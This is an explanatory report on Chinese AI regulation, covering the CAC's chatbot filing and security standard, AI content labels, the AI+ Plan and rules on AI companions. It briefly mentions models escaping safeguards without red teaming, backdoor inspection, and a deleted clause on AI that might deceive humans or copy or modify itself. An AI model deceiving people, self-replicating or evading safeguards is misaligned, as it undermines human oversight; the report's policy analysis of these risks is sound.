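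The rise since 2024 has several possible causes. More companies have built chatbots, and the April campaign may have pushed some already operating to apply. The process may also have become easier. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the volume and considering whether to reserve the full procedure for high-risk models. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and lower companies' compliance costs. The growth in local registration fits that promise, because apps built on approved models can register locally instead of going through the full procedure. Local registration may also have eased the burden on the small firms that L-squared worried about.

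### The security standard

The startup follows a technical standard to prepare three of its five attachments (the labelling rules, the keyword list and the test questions). Bit Wise explained the May 2024 draft in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. The standard is formally voluntary, but Bit Wise thought it might become binding in practice because companies have to submit these documents to get approval.

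An appendix lists 31 risks in five categories. Eight are violations of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven violate other people's rights, such as privacy. The remaining two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive uses such as medicine.

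Developers have to deal with these risks in the training data first. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, they check a sample against the 5 percent limit on illegal or harmful content that had worried Qi. They check again after collection, then filter everything. Finally, they inspect at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96 percent of these must be free of all 31 risks. They also check at least a tenth of the data with software, and 98 percent of that must pass. Developers must record where all the data came from, which several lawyers told Bit Wise was hard to enforce.

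To test the finished model, developers write at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and update them every month. They put at least 1,000 of these to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. They also write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, all on political or discriminatory subjects, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample. They write at least 500 more that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so a developer cannot pass by training a model to avoid Chinese politics altogether.

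Developers run these tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders said almost none had. This makes cheating possible, and L-squared thought companies could hide forbidden training data from regulators.

Officials appear to compensate by asking for more than the standard requires. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, reported that provincial CAC offices often demand higher scores. It advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent on the forbidden ones. NetEase may overstate the requirements because it profits when compliance looks difficult, but it also has good reason to know what regulators will accept.

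The tests have a large gap because they do not require red teaming, which means deliberately trying to get round a model's safeguards. Developers only have to ask questions and score the answers, so a determined user could still get round the safeguards of a model that passed. Bit Wise noted some other protections: providers must monitor what users type, Chinese chatbots usually end a conversation after a refusal, and a separate standard on machine learning deals with some kinds of attack.

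### From draft to national standard

The committee in charge of China's cybersecurity standards released a first draft in October 2023 and three more versions after it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the three later versions: the technical document of February 2024 (*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024), the draft that Bit Wise explained (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2024), and the final standard (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026). The 31 risks and the numerical thresholds stayed the same, but several other provisions changed.

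| Subject | February 2024 | May 2024 draft | April 2025 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent acceptable answers | Main text | Reference appendix | Main text |
| Extreme risks | Providers should pay attention to them | No mention | No mention |
| Building on another company's model | Only if its developer has filed it | No rule | No rule |
| Supply chain for chips and software | Providers assess it | Providers assess it | No rule |
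| Backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave) | No rule | Monitor input for such attacks | Inspect the model regularly |
| Models that run on a user's device | No rule | No rule | Content checks and security updates |

The February 2024 document had a single sentence on extreme risks. Providers were to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The committee attached no test to this sentence, so deleting it did not change what developers had to do, but it left the standard with no reference to AI that escapes human control.

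The deleted rule on other companies' models mattered more for business. Some readers had taken it as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3, but some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still win approval if it fine-tuned a foreign model enough and showed that the result complied. Under the final standard, the finished service must still meet the same thresholds.

The final standard took effect on 1 November 2025. More than half of it explains how to check compliance, including how many records an assessor should inspect. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business, DeepSeek and NetEase all helped to draft it, but industry did not get everything it wanted. In April 2024 Alibaba had argued for looser control of training data and more restrictions on output instead, but the final standard kept the 5 percent limit. Red teaming is still not compulsory, and the closest measure to it, a bank of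 questions that could draw risky answers from the model, is optional. CSET doubted that the authorities could enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### The comparison with SB 1047

The headline of Bit Wise's first article alludes to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, such as mass casualties. It would not have had officials test or approve models before release, whereas Chinese officials do test them first, mainly for political content. Bit Wise suggested that a licensing system like China's could become a powerful tool for governing the risks of future frontier models.

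The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) probably wouldn't need a new law to add a test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It already has much of the necessary authority, and companies are used to giving it access before launch and waiting for its consent. It has also widened the registry's purpose before, from recording recommendation algorithms to vetting chatbots, and it continues to handle new kinds of product. The approvals it announced for September and October 2026 include three services that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion.

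Getting a reliable answer would be much harder. A censor can judge a political answer by reading it, but testing for dangerous capabilities takes specialists who can draw out abilities that a model does not show in ordinary conversation. When ByteDance staff met the CAC about the company's recommendation algorithms, they had to use metaphors because the officials understood so little of the technology. The CAC has since had several years to learn, and it could hire outside experts. But it approved 133 services in September and October 2026 alone, so it would have to choose a few for closer study.

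The filing also comes at the wrong point to address some of the worst risks, because it covers only services for the Chinese public. A company can use a powerful model internally, or offer it only abroad, without going through the CAC's tests. Bit Wise expected that some companies might launch overseas first while they waited for approval at home. Unlike the Chinese filing, SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers before they began training.

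Chinese regulators have begun to address some of these risks by other means. Since March 2026, according to Legal 500, outside experts have had to review certain high-risk AI research, including highly autonomous systems that could endanger safety or health. The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, is not binding. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a law under which high-risk AI would need an actual licence. The State Council said in May 2026 that it would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, but the government has not published a draft.

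## AI content labels and the AI+ Plan

The CAC tests chatbots before launch and relies on labels to help people recognize AI-made material once it is circulating. Meanwhile, the State Council has been pressing the whole country to use more AI, which ChinaTalk suspects is one reason officials have enforced the labels weakly.

### What has to carry a label

The labelling duty is older than the deep synthesis rules. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), who has also written for ChinaTalk, traces its history in OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026). Since January 2020, inauthentic audio and video made with deep learning have needed a prominent label. The recommendation algorithm rules then required platforms to label any unmarked synthetic material they found before passing it on. The deep synthesis rules extended the duty to text and images and also required a hidden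 technical mark on everything, but left the details open.

The 2025 labelling measures and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, filled in those details when they took effect on 1 September 2025. ChinaTalk's February 2026 article *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* summarizes the standard. The label on an image must measure at least 5 percent of the image's shortest side. Audio needs a spoken notice or a tone that signals "AI" in the style of Morse code, and video needs a notice at the beginning and end. Each file must also contain metadata, which software can read but viewers do not see. The metadata names the company whose service made the file and gives the content an identification number.

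The AI service applies these labels, and app stores check that it does so before listing its app. Users must declare AI-made content when they post it. Social media platforms look for the metadata, run their own detection and add a visible label to anything confirmed, declared or suspected to be AI-made.

Under an exception in Article 9 of the measures, a user can ask for a file without the visible label, provided that the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. The metadata has to stay in the file.

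### "Nothingburger, sadly"

ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) assessed the labels three months after they became compulsory. Irene Zhang, whom ChinaTalk later credited with the passage, wrote that companies had rushed to comply in September and then lost momentum. She saw unlabelled AI content almost every day on WeChat and the social network Xiaohongshu (Rednote), and hardly anyone labelled AI-written text. She wondered whether the labels protected people from misinformation or just let platforms avoid responsibility.

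The February article reached the same conclusion, also from browsing Chinese social media, and suggested several causes. Clips made with OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo are popular in China but lack the metadata that Chinese platforms look for. The platforms compete fiercely, and none wants to be the strictest. The government also has reasons to be lenient with AI video. State media praise it as an economic stimulus, state television broadcasts it, and clips that mock the United States tend to circulate without trouble.

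ChinaTalk also noted that ByteDance was promoting watermark-free downloads from its video model Seedance 2.0. This is weaker evidence that ByteDance was defying the labeling rules than it seems. According to OCPL, that version of Seedance is for users overseas, so the Chinese rules do not cover it, although people in China can reach it through a VPN and post the results there. Inside China, Article 9 allows watermark-free files on certain conditions, and ByteDance's Dreamina service sells them to subscribers.

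In February 2026, the authorities announced the removal of more than 543,000 items and penalties against 13,421 accounts (TechNode, 2026). Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called this the first major action disclosed since labels became compulsory. ChinaTalk was unimpressed, calculating that the removals came to well under 1 percent of the videos posted in a single day on TikTok (roughly 34 million) and Meta's platforms (100 million).

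TikTok and Meta are a poor comparison because neither serves mainland China, and the CAC acted on Chinese platforms such as Weibo, Douyin and WeChat. OCPL gives a better figure of more than 130 million videos uploaded to the Chinese internet each day. This happens to be close to ChinaTalk's foreign total, so the removals still equal about 0.4 percent of one day's uploads. But even the Chinese figure is a poor measure of enforcement, since it includes ordinary videos and properly labelled AI ones. A comparison with the amount of unlabelled AI content would be more useful, but neither ChinaTalk nor OCPL has estimated that amount.

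### Ten months of enforcement

Qian's study for OCPL covers nearly ten months of the labelling measures and largely supports ChinaTalk's coverage. It is not fully independent, because she cites ChinaTalk's observations of Rednote. But she did her own check in early June 2026 and still found many unlabelled videos on Rednote and WeChat that were obviously AI-made.

She puts more weight on technical problems than ChinaTalk does. Taking a screenshot or converting a file can strip out the metadata, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible watermarks. Platforms then have to rely on detection software. Commercial detectors scored 91 percent on wholly AI-made images but only 55 percent on real images partly altered by AI. Platforms also accuse innocent people, and some artists now livestream their work to prove that a human made it. The national standard specifies the size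 of a label but not how much unlabelled content a platform has to catch.

Qian also found that platforms' enforcement varies with their business interests. Rednote dealt with more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April 2026, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI, because automated accounts threaten the human contact its users come for. Platforms that earn money from the volume of traffic have less reason to act. She thinks regulators tolerate some non-compliance and use periodic campaigns to limit it.

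The campaigns have become larger, but their figures are hard to compare.

| Announced | Items removed | Accounts penalized | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 960,000 | 3,700 | Misuse of AI, including missing labels |
| February 2026 | 543,000 | 13,421 | Unlabelled AI content |
| May 2026 | 520,000 short videos | 68,000 | Fake, misleading or hard-to-verify short videos |
| September 2026 | 5.61 million | 49,000 | Misuse of AI, including false information, impersonation and harm to minors |

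OCPL cites the figure of 960,000 to show that enforcement achieves little, but CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) shows that the figure predates the labelling measures. The May figures, from Yicai Global (2026), count from January and may overlap with February's. The large September total, from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), includes much material that would have been illegal even if labelled.

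"Nothingburger" was a fair description in late 2025, but it is now too dismissive of the regulators' efforts. In March 2026 they told 12 major platforms to test and improve their labelling tools. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) reports that in September the CAC included a labelling violation among its published enforcement cases. A further rule that took effect that month requires a notice in every episode of an AI-made micro-drama, a popular kind of very short serial (香港中通社, *中國9月起施行新規*, 2026). It is still unknown whether viewers now see labels on a larger share of AI content.

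### The AI+ Plan

The AI+ Plan directs every ministry and provincial government to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. In *China's New AI Plan*, Irene Zhang (2025) compared it for ChinaTalk with America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration had released in July.

| Subject | AI+ Plan | America's AI Action Plan |
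|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Transform China's economy and society | Stay ahead of China |
| Open source | Academic awards for contributors; tools with international influence | Easier access to computing power for universities and startups |
| Jobs | More automated services; assessment of employment risks | Training for electricians and technicians; studies of AI's effects |
| Other countries | Wider access to AI, with the United Nations at the centre | Exports of American hardware and software to allies |
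| Mentions of "national security" | 1 | 24 |

The single mention of national security is about domestic governance, and the Chinese plan does not mention the military. Zhang took this as a sign of what the State Council wanted to say in public, not as evidence that the army had no plans for AI. Counting only the phrase "national security" also exaggerates the contrast a little, since the State Council already calls for "security and controllability" in the Plan's opening paragraph.

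Zhang described the AI+ Plan as about as accelerationist as the Party could produce, with AI safety confined to one item near the end. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who helped draft it, said in an interview that the drafters had agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". The Plan also calls for a style of government that tolerates mistakes. Zhang concluded that worries about impolitic model output would not seriously slow Chinese adoption, although ChinaTalk's writers had feared in 2023 that they would.

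Her article gets two details slightly wrong. She dates the Plan to 28 August 2025, but Matt Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* gives 26 August. That date also fits her own count of 34 days after the American plan, which came out on 23 July. She also writes that 70 percent "of the country" should have adopted AI devices and agents by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. CSET's translation of the Plan (State Council, 2025) has the same percentages and years, but they refer to a "penetration rate" for smart devices and AI agents, and the translation doesn't specify what the percentage is of.

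Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese specialists in law or policy, whether the targets covered the six fields or the whole economy. They gave different answers, and most said the text was unclear. He thinks the targets are close to impossible to meet and cannot be measured. Zhang called them more symbolic than rigorous, though she expected them to push ambitious officials into starting AI programmes.

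The two writers interpreted differently the sentence that tells officials to assess AI's risks to employment and reduce its impact. Zhang thought it weak because it gives no ministry a specific task. She recalled that state companies laid off 34 million workers between 1995 and 2001, and feared that the government might again sacrifice workers to a national goal. Sheehan thought the sentence was very significant because he had seen no higher-level document that directly addressed unemployment caused by AI. Both can be right, since leaders may be worried about jobs but not have decided what to do. The gig work guidelines of April 2026 and the greater prominence of jobs in Sheehan's later survey of policy specialists suggest that the worry was real.

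### Will the Plan work?

Sheehan compares the Plan to a "call-and-response". Beijing declares a technology a priority, and local officials, companies and investors respond with whatever projects they think will please it. Many of the projects are wasteful, but he believes that similar plans for the internet in 2015 and AI in 2017 sped up both industries.

He doubted it would work as well this time. Government revenue had fallen from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent, so local officials had less to spend. Investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped from around $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and investors still remembered the crackdown on technology firms. AI is also harder to install than the services that spread in the 2010s. A restaurant could start taking orders through an app fairly easily, but a factory may have to reorganize its production around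 AI.

Sheehan also made the case for optimism. Rich cities such as Shenzhen can still pay for experiments, and the Plan gives officials some political cover if those experiments fail. It could also encourage courts to let companies train models on copyrighted work, which costs the government nothing. On balance, though, he leaned towards pessimism. If AI did spread quickly through China, he expected the cause to be an economic recovery, cheaper technology or determined entrepreneurs rather than the Plan.

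ChinaTalk's year-end review called the Plan a "big deal" with "results unknown", and that is still about right. Sheehan thinks such plans have most of their effect within roughly two years, or by August 2027 for this one. Private money has returned to the best-known developers since he wrote. Z.ai's value soared after its stock market listing, and Schneider said in mid-2026 that DeepSeek was raising billions. This only partly weakens Sheehan's point about investors, because he was also worried about the specialist startups that fit AI into other companies' work.

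### The state and private capital

Schneider thinks private money and competition drive Chinese AI more than government planning does. The podcast Unsupervised Learning describes his view this way in its summary of a December 2025 interview, *Jordan Schneider, Host of China Talk, on AI Race*, and likens DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to Silicon Valley startups. Schneider himself made a similar argument in a mid-2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*.

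He said that Chinese venture capitalists and large technology companies were paying for Chinese developers to give their models away, now that foreign investors had mostly left. He said the food delivery company Meituan builds models basically because its chief executive is rich and thinks they are cool. He also denied that releasing open-weight models began as a state strategy. Chinese companies gave early models away because nobody would have tried them otherwise, and Xi Jinping took up the idea later, praising openness in a July 2026 speech. (The AI+ Plan had endorsed open source almost a year before.) Schneider added that the government might start paying for open models if it came to see them as a way to hurt American companies and win influence abroad.

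Schneider described the state's attitude between 2018 and 2025 as "benign neglect", in which officials only really cared whether models talked about Tiananmen. The phrase fits the financing of the leading developers better than it fits regulation, which it oversimplifies. In those years the CAC regulated recommendation algorithms (including those that manage couriers), deepfakes, chatbots and AI labels, and by Sheehan's account it basically blocked the wide release of language models for the first eight months of 2023.

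Kyle Chan, who was a researcher at Princeton and the RAND Corporation in 2025, gives the state a larger role. *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, describes government support at every level of the industry, from chips to applications. It predicts that this support will probably speed up Chinese progress, mainly by helping with research, talent, computing power and applications. According to RAND's *Will China's Industrial Policy Help It Win the AI Race?* (2025), *Full Stack* also finds some waste.

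Chan and Schneider disagree less than it first appears. Schneider mostly explains who funds the companies and chooses what they build, while Chan explains where the companies get some of their resources. Private investors can pay for a model whose developers trained at public universities and rent subsidized computers. But Schneider's argument implies that the state matters more than he says. He believes computing power will matter most in the long run, and estimates that the rest of the world has 10 to 12 times as much as China. If computing power is that scarce in China, public subsidies for it could matter a great deal even when private investors supply most of the money.

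In Sheehan's account of earlier plans, the division between state and market is also less sharp. He thinks those plans worked mainly because private investors took the government's announcements as a sign of where to make money.

### How far "emotional consumption" could go

The AI+ Plan encourages "emotional consumption" among other consumer uses, and Sheehan notes that it also promotes AI for comfort and companionship. In September 2025, Zhang read the plan's consumer section as a green light for entrepreneurs and thought crackdowns were unlikely in the near future. In its December review, ChinaTalk asked how far the state would let emotional consumption go as AI companions became more alluring. The CAC published draft rules on AI companions by the end of that month.

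Qian had already pointed out in *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends*, written for ChinaTalk in late 2025, that China's AI Safety Governance Framework had just listed addiction to human-like AI as a risk. The framework also mentioned challenges to traditional views on childbirth. Market analysts believe that most users of Chinese companion apps are adult women, and Qian argued that a government worried about the birth rate would see AI boyfriends as a threat.

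The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Five agencies signed them, including the CAC and the NDRC, the economic planning ministry that Sheehan identifies as the AI+ Plan's real author. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article. The rules cover services that imitate a person and provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, work assistants or educational tools.

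Providers may not encourage emotional dependence or manipulate users into decisions that harm them. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, let them leave as soon as they ask, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if someone appears suicidal. They may not offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other companion services. A provider must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Serious violations can bring fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, the same range the CAC dropped from its generative AI rules in 2023. Fines can reach 200,000 yuan if the violations endanger life or health and cause harm.

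The rules only modestly support Qian's suspicion about births. They bar providers from damaging users' real relationships, which could reflect concern about marriage, but they still allow adults to have an AI boyfriend.

The final text was easier on companies than the draft, as had also happened with the Interim Measures. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) had predicted two of the changes. Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC would apply such strict requirements to every chatbot, and the final rules narrowed the scope. They also expected it to soften a requirement that companies get each user's consent before training models on conversations, and the final rules require separate consent only for sensitive personal information. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) notes that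 the CAC also dropped a requirement that a human take over conversations about suicide. The CAC strengthened the protections for children and added childcare to the uses it encourages, alongside care for the elderly.

The largest companies went further than the text required. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, the two most popular AI apps in China, shut down user-built characters with about ten days' notice. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so. One user told Fortune (2026) that it was "like we were forced to be separated by our parents".

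Zhang's forecast was wrong about companions, although the state has restricted the business without shutting it down. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that smaller apps kept running and that ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its companion app. Maoxiang's privacy policy said only that it "may" verify a user's age. When *Beijing Daily* tried the app's mode for minors, only four characters remained: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a classical Chinese tutor and a homework helper.
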